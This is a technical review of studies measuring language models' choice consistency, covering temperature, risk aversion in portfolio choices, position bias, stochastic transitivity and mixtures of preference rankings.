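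Helzner's sensitivity parameter, alpha (α), takes the place of 1/T in the softmax formula, and expected utility takes the place of the score:

P(r) = exp(α·V(r)) / Σⱼ exp(α·V(j)).

V(r) is the expected utility of option r, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If alpha is zero, the model chooses at random. The researcher sets the temperature but estimates alpha from the model's choices.

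GPT-4o's median alpha on the urns fell as temperature rose, from 110.4 at temperature 0 to 106.9 at 0.3, 99.5 at 0.7, 84.0 at 1.0 and 52.2 at 1.5. If two gambles differed by 0.02 in expected utility (six cents if utility is proportional to money), the model would choose the better one 90% of the time with an alpha of 110.4 and 74% of the time with an alpha of 52.2.

Helzner then fits a straight line to alpha against temperature in each of the four combinations.

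| Model and task | Change in alpha per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| Claude, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |
| Claude, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, an earlier write-up, also gives a slope of −48.0 for GPT-4o on the urns. That number is wrong because the code divided two quantities calculated on different conventions, which made the slope 1.25 times too steep. A line through the five medians has a slope of about −38.5, which agrees with the corrected figure.

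GPT-4o clearly became less consistent at high temperatures, but most of the evidence comes from the highest temperature, 1.5. *Prior Calibration, Model Checks, and the Per-LLM Ellsberg Results* (Helzner, 2026) reports a 0.98 probability that the model's consistency declined on the urns, which falls to 0.77 when the analysis leaves out that temperature.

The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the urns, its median alpha went up and down, from 85.4 at temperature 0 to 56.1, 82.3, 53.0 and finally 66.4 at temperature 1. On the insurance task, Helzner calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper, which would cut alpha roughly in half between temperatures 0 and 1. The experiment would probably have missed a decline as steep as GPT-4o's on the same task.

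The two models are also hard to compare. *Factorial Synthesis* (Helzner, 2026) notes that OpenAI allows temperatures up to 2 and Anthropic only up to 1, and that the same temperature may not produce the same amount of randomness in both companies' models. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026) describes the comparison as exploratory, because two of the four combinations were added only after the first result failed to replicate with a different model and task.

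GPT-4o's figures suggest that much of the noise did not come from the temperature setting. If the model's scores were proportional to expected utility and sampling were the only source of error, alpha would be inversely proportional to temperature. Alpha would then fall by 70% between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, but the median fell by only 21%. Under greedy decoding, the model would make no errors and alpha would be infinite, but the estimate was 110.4.

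Part of this discrepancy is statistical, because the intervals around each estimate are wide and Helzner's analysis assumes from the outset that very large values of alpha are unlikely. Some choices may also depart from expected utility for reasons other than the random draw. For example, a model's written assessment of a gamble might be wrong, and its choices might then consistently follow from that error. Alpha describes the whole process of assessing and choosing, so we cannot use it to tell where the errors arise.

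### Why alpha cannot detect ambiguity aversion

Helzner explains that a model averse to ambiguity need not have a low alpha, even though it violates SEU. His analysis estimates the model's beliefs along with its sensitivity, alpha, so it can account for a dislike of gambles with unknown odds by assigning them pessimistic probabilities. The model would then appear to maximise expected utility reliably.

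The maxmin chooser with the 30-to-70 range, for example, treats a bet on either colour as having a 30% chance of winning. This is a contradiction in Ellsberg's problem, where the two chances must add up to 100%. But Helzner's analysis assigns probabilities to the prizes of each gamble, not to the colours of the balls. It describes each of the 30 gambles with 32 numbers derived from the model's assessment, which is enough to give every gamble its own probabilities. The chances for red and black therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and the contradiction disappears.

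Ambiguity aversion would lower alpha only where it led to choices that pessimistic beliefs could not also produce. For example, a model might avoid a gamble with unknown odds whenever the menu includes one with known odds, but value it normally otherwise. No fixed set of beliefs about that gamble fits both kinds of choice, so the analysis would treat some of them as errors and estimate a lower alpha. A low alpha could therefore reflect either ambiguity aversion or ordinary noise. A model with a high alpha could still be ambiguity averse if pessimistic beliefs fit its choices equally well.

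Estimating alpha separately for the gambles with known, partly known and mostly unknown odds, instead of pooling them, would show whether choices become less consistent as the odds become less clear. Helzner says that to measure an attitude to ambiguity, the analysis would need a parameter for it, such as the weight a chooser gives to the worst case.

### What remains when the random draw is removed

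Two studies of other kinds of preference suggest that changing the temperature often makes little difference to a model's overall pattern of answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries in pairs on six traits, in five contexts. It repeated the experiment at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 and compared the rankings with those at temperature 1. At every temperature, the average correlation was at least 0.976, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. This is the result we would expect from the arithmetic if the model's leans are stable, because a ranking depends more on which option wins each comparison than on the margin.

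*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that when models simulated people's preferences, they gave unpopular options more support than real people did. Lowering either temperature or top-p to 0.2 did not correct this, so the excess support evidently did not come from random sampling.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to write out the probabilities. In the main task, they gave a model a list of 300 American airports and asked how likely a traveller was to choose each destination. They tested nine models with downloadable weights. They also used restaurants and consumer products to check that the results were not specific to travel, but none of the tasks involved gambles.

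The researchers ran each prompt 20 times. For flights from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B named 32 different destinations across 20 answers at temperature 0.2, and 27 under greedy decoding. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B named 100 in both conditions. Most of the variety therefore remained without random sampling, mainly because each answer is a list, which can contain many destinations even when greedy decoding selects the most likely token at each step. The 20 greedy answers were also not all identical, which Huang and colleagues attribute to rounding on the graphics processors.

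Repeated answers agreed more on the most likely destinations than on the unlikely ones. Across six combinations of airport and traveller, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the average number of destinations from 30.5 to 41.8 and reduced the top five's share of the probability from 57% to 49%. The distributions were already broad at the lowest temperature.

Huang and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B to name a single destination, which is closer to asking it to choose an urn. At temperature 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 runs. At temperature 1, it chose O'Hare in 97% of runs and Chicago Midway in the rest. Under the temperature formula, odds of 97 to 3 at temperature 1 become about 35 million to 1 at temperature 0.2, which fits these results well. O'Hare's lead was already large at temperature 1, so the low temperature did not create it.

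But when the same model wrote out its probabilities, it gave even the most likely destination only about 17% on average. So a model can choose one option almost every time under ordinary sampling while describing it as only modestly more likely than the alternatives. If the same is true of urns, choosing one bet nearly 100% of the time at temperature 1 would rule out sampling noise and show a large gap between the scores, but the model might still describe the two bets as almost equally attractive.

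## Do the scores behind a model's choices behave like a utility function?

For choices under risk, the scores behave partly like a utility function. The economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster make the strongest case for reading a model's answers as revealed preferences, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios with known risks. The models' scores rose with expected return and fell with risk in a regular way, as a utility function requires. But the scores also depended on details that should make no difference to an investor, such as which portfolio the prompt listed first. Because all the odds were known, the experiment measures attitudes to risk but does not directly measure attitudes to ambiguity.

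### Softmax as a random utility model

Economists use random utility models to describe people who choose differently on different occasions. In these models, the chooser adds a random shock to the fixed value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. In the conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden published in the early 1970s, the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail.

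Sampling a token has the same form. If uᵢ is the score of token i, T the temperature and εᵢ a Gumbel shock, the total is

Uᵢ = uᵢ + T·εᵢ.

Buchanan and Foster prove that taking the token with the highest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities. A Gumbel shock is smaller than x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Token i wins if the shock of every rival j is smaller than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T. For a given εᵢ, write t for exp(−εᵢ). Rival j then falls short with probability exp(−t·exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)). The shocks are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and averaging over all possible values of εᵢ gives

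P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−K·t) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T).

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/T) gives the softmax formula. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this result to sample tokens, adding Gumbel noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total.

In a conference talk, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026), Buchanan and Foster call the match "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor". The match is useful in practice because economists have to infer the fixed values from people's choices, whereas anyone who can download a model's weights can read its scores directly.

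### Any scores fit the form

The equivalence holds for every token a model samples, because the logarithms of any set of positive probabilities can serve as the scores. For example, when a model completes "The capital of France is", the scores of "Paris" and "Lyon" are utilities in the same formal sense. The theorem therefore holds whether a model's tendency to choose the known urn comes from ambiguity aversion or from position bias.

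Evidence of a preference therefore has to come from comparing prompts. Buchanan and Foster assume that each score equals κ·V plus a constant, where V is the option's utility and κ (kappa) converts utility into score points. The constant is the same for every option in a prompt, so it cancels when those options are compared. The important assumption is that κ stays the same across prompts. Without it, the amount of noise could vary freely from one pair of lotteries to the next, and the theory would predict only that people choose the lottery they prefer more than half of the time, as Sung and Wincelberg (2026) explain in *Risk Aversion Reversals*.

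### The portfolio task and six tests

Each prompt described two options for an annual portfolio, gave the expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary) of both, and told the model to reply with only A or B. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, for a total of 170 portfolios. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next token was its answer.

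Seven of the models have downloadable weights, and for these Buchanan and Foster read the scores of A and B from a single pass. The other five are proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For most tests on these, the researchers ran each prompt 20 to 50 times at temperature 1, with no top-p cut-off, and counted the answers. Google's model reports token probabilities, so a single run was enough for several tests.

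| Test | Menu | What a stable utility function implies |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any pair | All the probability goes to the listed labels |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio as both A and B | Each label gets half |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk | That portfolio gets more than half |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, two at a time | If the first beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third |
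| Continuity | Steps from a portfolio worse than a reference to one better than it | The steps pass through indifference |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A pair, then the same pair plus a third portfolio worse than both | The odds between the original two stay the same |

Every test gives an average between 0 and 1, but some tests are easier to pass than others. A model that chose at random would pass the transitivity test half the time. The continuity test uses only paths where the model already ranks one end above the reference and the other below it, so most models should pass it.

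The reflexivity and independence tests allow partial scores. For reflexivity, a 75–25 split between identical portfolios scores 0.5. For independence, the score is 2/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the size of the change in the log odds when the third portfolio appears. No change scores 1, and a change of 1 in the log odds scores 0.54.

### Working one menu through the estimator

Buchanan and Foster assume that the utility of a portfolio is

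V = μ − β·R, with R = μ² + σ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. R is the average squared return. A positive β (beta) means risk aversion, and a β of zero means that only the expected return matters.

Suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a risky one has a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 35%. R is 64 + 400 = 464 for the safe portfolio and 196 + 1,225 = 1,421 for the risky one. The risky portfolio has 6 more points of return and 957 more units of R, so a chooser is indifferent between the two if β is 6/957, or about 0.0063.

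The estimates for Qwen3-8B are κ = 0.311 and β = 0.00306. The risky portfolio is worth 6 − 0.00306 × 957 = 3.07 more than the safe one, and multiplying by κ gives it a score advantage of about 0.96. But in the main set of menus, this model also favoured option A by about 0.30 on average. If the safe portfolio is A, A's score minus B's should be 0.30 − 0.96 = −0.66, and the model should choose the risky portfolio 66% of the time. If the risky portfolio is A, the difference should be 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26, and the model should choose it 78% of the time.

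To remove this bias, the researchers ran every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the two gaps:

½ × (−0.66 − 1.26) = −0.96.

The 0.30 cancels because it favours A both times, while the risky portfolio's lead changes sign. The method works for any position bias that is the same size in both layouts, even if it varies from menu to menu. Half the sum of the gaps gives the bias.

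One menu yields one equation, 6κ − 957κβ = 0.96, which is not enough to find both κ and β. Suppose a second menu offers a 6% return with a standard deviation of 15%, or 9% with 40%, and the corrected lead of the risky portfolio is −0.42. Then 3κ − 1,420κβ = −0.42, and solving the two equations gives back κ ≈ 0.31 and β ≈ 0.0031. Buchanan and Foster used 680 menus and their mirror images for most of the open models. No single pair of values fits every menu exactly, so they chose the pair with the smallest total squared error.

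When only sampled answers are available, they instead choose the κ and β that make the observed answers most likely. They ran 400 menus and their mirror images 20 times each. Temperature doesn't affect the estimate of β, because β is a ratio of two coefficients and temperature rescales both equally.

Swapping the portfolios changes both the label and the list position of each one, so it cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picking one of up to 160 candidates favoured early ones even when the numbering ran backwards. Both results suggest order matters more than the label.

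### Consistent about risk and return

After the correction for position, whenever one portfolio on a menu had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. All twelve models scored 1.000 on continuity. The table gives the results that differ between models.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | κ | β | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.936 |
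| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.977 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.897 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.939 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.634 |
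| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.886 |

The fit for the first seven models is R², the share of the variation in the score gaps that the formula explains. For the other five it is a pseudo-R², a similar measure for sampled choices that is usually lower, so the fit values are not comparable between the two groups.

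Transitivity is far above the 50% that random choice would produce. The lowest result is given as 0.957 in the paper's text but 0.857 in its table, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which is about one failure in seven. These rates don't show whether the failures are random.

Every estimate of β is positive, so all twelve models were risk averse. The estimates range from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral, which is almost four times as large. On the menu with the 8% and 14% portfolios, and with position bias removed, Qwen3-8B should take the risky portfolio 72% of the time, while Ministral should take the safe one 62% of the time.

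A model with a higher β can still choose the safe option less often, because its choices also depend on κ. Suppose two portfolios both return 8%, with standard deviations of 20% and 35%. The estimates imply that Gemma 4 chooses the safer one 99.6% of the time and Ministral only 71%, although Ministral's β is more than twice as high. Ministral's higher β means that more return is needed to offset a given risk, but its lower κ means that its preferences affect its scores only weakly.

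Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found a similar regularity in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, where twelve models chose between standard and premium products. Doubling the relative price of the premium product reduced its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points. But the average model was more than twice as likely to buy the premium product when the prompt gave a reason for indulgence, such as a small reward the buyer had just earned.

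### Identical portfolios and irrelevant ones

When both options were the same portfolio, most models did not split their answers evenly between the two labels. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a reflexivity score of 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they picked the same label more than 95% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their data show that the bias also affects choices between different portfolios. They counted how often each of the open models chose the same position in both layouts of a menu, meaning that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk,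 and in 42% of those where the formula gave both portfolios the same utility. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that grade other models' answers, where position matters most when the answers are of similar quality.

The third portfolio in the independence test is worse than both of the others, so it should not affect the choice between them. Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees this independence, because the odds between two tokens depend only on their two scores. The psychologist Duncan Luce stated the condition as an axiom in 1959. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) describes an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu, that a near-copy of one option should mainly take choices away from the option it copies. The objection does not apply to a portfolio that is worse than both others, which hardly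 anyone should choose. But adding that portfolio changes the prompt, and the model can then score the original two differently.

The independence scores run from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster write that the models with the worst position bias also did worst here, but the correlation between the reflexivity and independence columns of the table is only about 0.24. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on independence, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 on reflexivity and 0.327 on independence.

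Part of the spread arises because the index measures changes in score points, so models with larger scores tend to do worse on it. If every menu had the average result, the third portfolio would change the log odds by about 2.7 for Gemma 4 and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing by κ converts these changes into points of expected return, about 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama. Llama therefore had less stable valuations than Gemma 4, despite having the best independence score.

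Large changes in the log odds can also have little effect on the choices. If a model's lead for one portfolio falls from 6 points to 4, the probability of choosing it drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%, yet the independence score is 0.24. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, added a third job candidate to a choice between two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more likely to hire a candidate who was better than the newcomer in every respect if the other original candidate was not. A newcomer who was worse than both had little effect on the choice probabilities, which may be because even a large change in the log odds can barely change the probabilities.

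Models' scores can also depend on the list of options in tasks that involve no preference. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested models that sort bank customers' messages and other short texts into categories. When they added a third category to a list of two, the log odds between the original two typically changed by 0.7 to 1.1 for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which had the whole list in its prompt, and by 0.01 to 0.03 for a model that scored each category separately. A model can therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives because it reads all the options together, whatever it prefers.

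### Other wordings and other menus

Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with two other prompts. One presented the same numbers in a compact format, and the other replaced words such as "options" and "choose" with neutral synonyms.

| Estimate of β | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
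| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3-8B barely changed. Ministral went from the most risk averse of the seven to about as risk averse as Gemma 4. With the compact prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was close to risk neutral. Its β was 0.00015 with a standard error of about 0.0001, so it is not clearly different from zero. The finding that every model is risk averse therefore depends on the wording for at least one model, and Llama's β varied far more between prompts than the estimates varied across the twelve models. The ranking on dominance menus held under every change of wording.

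Structural estimates of other preferences have the same weakness. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly models dislike unequal divisions of money, but hiding the social context made the models keep more for themselves.

The choice of menus had less effect on β. The researchers chose the main menus to give the most precise estimates, which favours pairs with large differences in return and risk. When they drew menus at random instead, β stayed close to its original value in all seven models, but R² fell from 0.89–0.98 to 0.48–0.71. The formula evidently captures the main trend in the scores but misses much of what decides closer choices. Position bias was less stable than β. In Qwen3-8B, it went from 0.30 in favour of A to 0.97 against A.

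### Training a model to have a chosen utility function

A working estimator should recover a utility function that researchers have trained into a model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce two versions with target β values of 0.0001 (almost risk neutral) and 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap that the target implies, κ(Δμ − βΔR), where Δ is the difference between A and B. Training then reduced the difference between this target gap and the model's actual gap. Extra terms penalised the model for treating identical portfolios differently or reacting to a dominated third portfolio.

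On menus not included in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560, both with an R² above 0.99. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Intervals calculated from its reported standard errors narrowly exclude both targets, but the differences are too small to matter for most choices.

This is good evidence that the estimator works and that a language model can represent a utility function of this kind. But the training directly rewarded scores of the required form, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models already have one.

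Earlier versions, trained mainly to match the score gaps, fitted the utility formula almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.998, but scored only 0.587 and 0.355 on independence. A model's scores can therefore follow a utility function closely across pairs of options and still change when a third option appears. The extra terms raised the independence scores to 0.800 and 0.948.

Results from the near risk-neutral version also confirm that the independence index depends on the size of the scores. When the researchers trained this version with target κ values of 1, 2 and 4, its independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496.

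### How far the case reaches

The experiment measures a model's immediate, one-token answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often misrepresent what chat models go on to write, and that they show more bias towards particular options. Ending the prompt with "I choose Option" reduces the mismatch, because the next token has to be a label for the sentence to make sense. It doesn't remove it, since Llama 3.1 70B still put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

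The portfolio prompt is also easier than most gambles because it states the expected return. To compare a chance of a prize with a sure payment, a model has to multiply, and Tak and colleagues found that without extended reasoning, models' choices often hardly responded to the difference in expected value.

None of the twelve was a reasoning model. Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open models to explain their choices before making them. All four remained risk averse, but their position bias grew (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example), and in Qwen3-8B it changed direction. Models trained to reason seem to behave differently from ordinary models told to explain their answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that reasoning models were insensitive to order, and that the choices of the leading ones correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a chooser who maximises expected payoff. Such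 a chooser has a β of zero, so the finding of universal risk aversion may not extend to reasoning models.

The quadratic formula is also an assumption. It has a technical advantage over the formulas economists use most often. Sung and Wincelberg show that, in a random utility model, those formulas sometimes predict that the more risk-averse of two people will take the riskier option more often, whatever the noise in each person's choices. The quadratic formula doesn't force this result, although differences in κ can still produce it, as with Ministral and Gemma 4. But quadratic utility peaks and then declines. With Ministral's β, it peaks at a return of 44%, beyond which extra profit lowers utility.

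*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared many utility formulas on six models' choices between lotteries. The quadratic formula was not the best for any of the models. The best formula predicted 94% of new choices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 60% for a small reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Some models may not have any of the simple utility functions for money that economists normally use.

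Even a perfect estimate of β would not predict how a model chooses between a known and an unknown urn. If red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, a $100 bet on red has an expected payoff of $50 and a standard deviation of $50 in both urns. The formula then gives both bets the same utility for every value of β, so something outside the formula must explain a consistent choice of the known urn. That could be an attitude to ambiguity, but it could also be the order of the options, since position alone decided 42% of the portfolio choices when utilities were equal.

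## Are contradictory choices random slips around one ranking?

A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted itself. Researchers usually treat such contradictions as random slips around a single ranking. That assumption is good at predicting which of two options a model will choose more often, but it often gets the probabilities wrong. This could be because the model has several rankings, or because the noise varies between pairs of options. Most of the evidence concerns jokes, moral dilemmas and facts. One experiment used gambles with known odds, but no experiment tested ambiguity.

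### The usual assumption

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they showed each pair in both orders. They then assumed that a model draws a fresh utility for each outcome every time it chooses. The draws for outcome x follow a bell curve with average μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, so

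P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The averages form a single ranking, and contradictions come from the spread around them.

The assumption worked well for large models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices overall, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. However, offering a higher-ranked outcome as a reward had no detectable effect on the quality of the models' work. When a prompt promised an outcome in return for the best essay or translation, judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked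 one 51.2% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues based these accuracy scores only on which option won each comparison, so a predicted share of 55% and an actual share of 95% would count as a match. They also averaged the results over both orders of the options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first, so each option's average share was 50%. The researchers interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, because GPT-4o consistently took the money when it was $10,000 and the car when the money was $1,000. Even so, the 50% came from two predictable answers, not from noise.

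### Strong stochastic transitivity

A stricter test uses the size of each majority. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If each option has one fixed score, and the random shocks are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

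This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least ½, it requires

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A share of 70% violates this condition, even though the model still chooses A more often than C and there is no cycle. The softmax formula predicts an exact share by multiplying the odds, 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which gives 6 to 1, or about 86%.

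Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this condition to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a list of 50 items: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers posed each comparison in four wordings, with the two items in both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

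For every triple of items, they measured how far the share for A over C fell short of the required minimum, then averaged the shortfalls. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they calculated each item's average win rate, fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' rates into the probability of choosing one over the other, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task.

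Pooling could have caused this excess, because a model that follows one ranking under one wording and a different one under another will look inconsistent overall. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and every model still showed an excess in every task. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. The smallest figures deserve little weight, because average win rates only approximate the underlying scores, but an excess of about nine points is much harder to dismiss.

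Some of the contradictions were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The letters used to label the options remain a possible artefact. According to the published procedure, the software drew two random letters for each pair and kept them for all wordings and both orders. If a model favours some letters over others, that bias would push different pairs in different directions, and holding the wording and order fixed would not remove it. Chawla and colleagues did not check the effect of labels separately. Buchanan and Foster found that labels made little difference in their portfolio task, but they tested other models.

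### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

A chooser that is consistent at any one moment can still produce a cycle over time, for example if it switches between three rankings and uses each a third of the time.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall share | A: 2/3 | B: 2/3 | C: 2/3 |

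The chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although every ranking is consistent.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who is meeting a student on campus. Given two possible meeting places, she always picks the one nearer to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her choices across the week form this cycle, even though distance cannot be cyclical and she is consistent on any given day.

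But mixtures of rankings cannot produce every pattern. A ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A, C above B, or both, so the share for C over A cannot exceed the sum of the shares for B over A and C over B. If a chooser takes A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, any mixture of rankings implies at least 80% for A over C. Regenwetter and colleagues used this limit, called the triangle inequality, to reanalyse human and animal data from more than 20 studies of supposedly intransitive choice. They found violations only about as often as chance would produce them.

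### How many rankings does each model have?

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. On each comparison, the chooser first picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the softmax formula with that ranking's scores:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

Here θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ranking k. The coin toss allows for models that decline to judge and say they are picking at random.

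The effective number of rankings depends on how common each one is. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as 1.38. For comparison, the human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
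| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, including three of the four tasks for both Gemma models. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4's single ranking favors protecting children and pregnant women and resembles the most common human ranking. But several rankings can't explain all the contradictions. With wording and order held fixed, OLMo 3's typical excess shortfall on half-lives was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the experiment, yet the mixture model found only one ranking there. A bias that differs from pair to pair, such as the one that letter labels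 could create, may have caused those contradictions.

The high numbers are uncertain too. The maximum was five, so 4.89 may mean only that the fit used as many rankings as it was allowed, and in simulations the method recovered five rankings less reliably than smaller numbers. The researchers also pooled answers over all wordings and orders before fitting the mixture, so some of the rankings may apply only to particular prompts. More fundamentally, win rates do not determine the rankings behind them. A chooser that splits evenly on every pair from A, B and C may be alternating between A > B > C and C > B > A, using all six possible rankings equally, or tossing a coin. Only the mixture model's assumptions favour one of these descriptions over the others.

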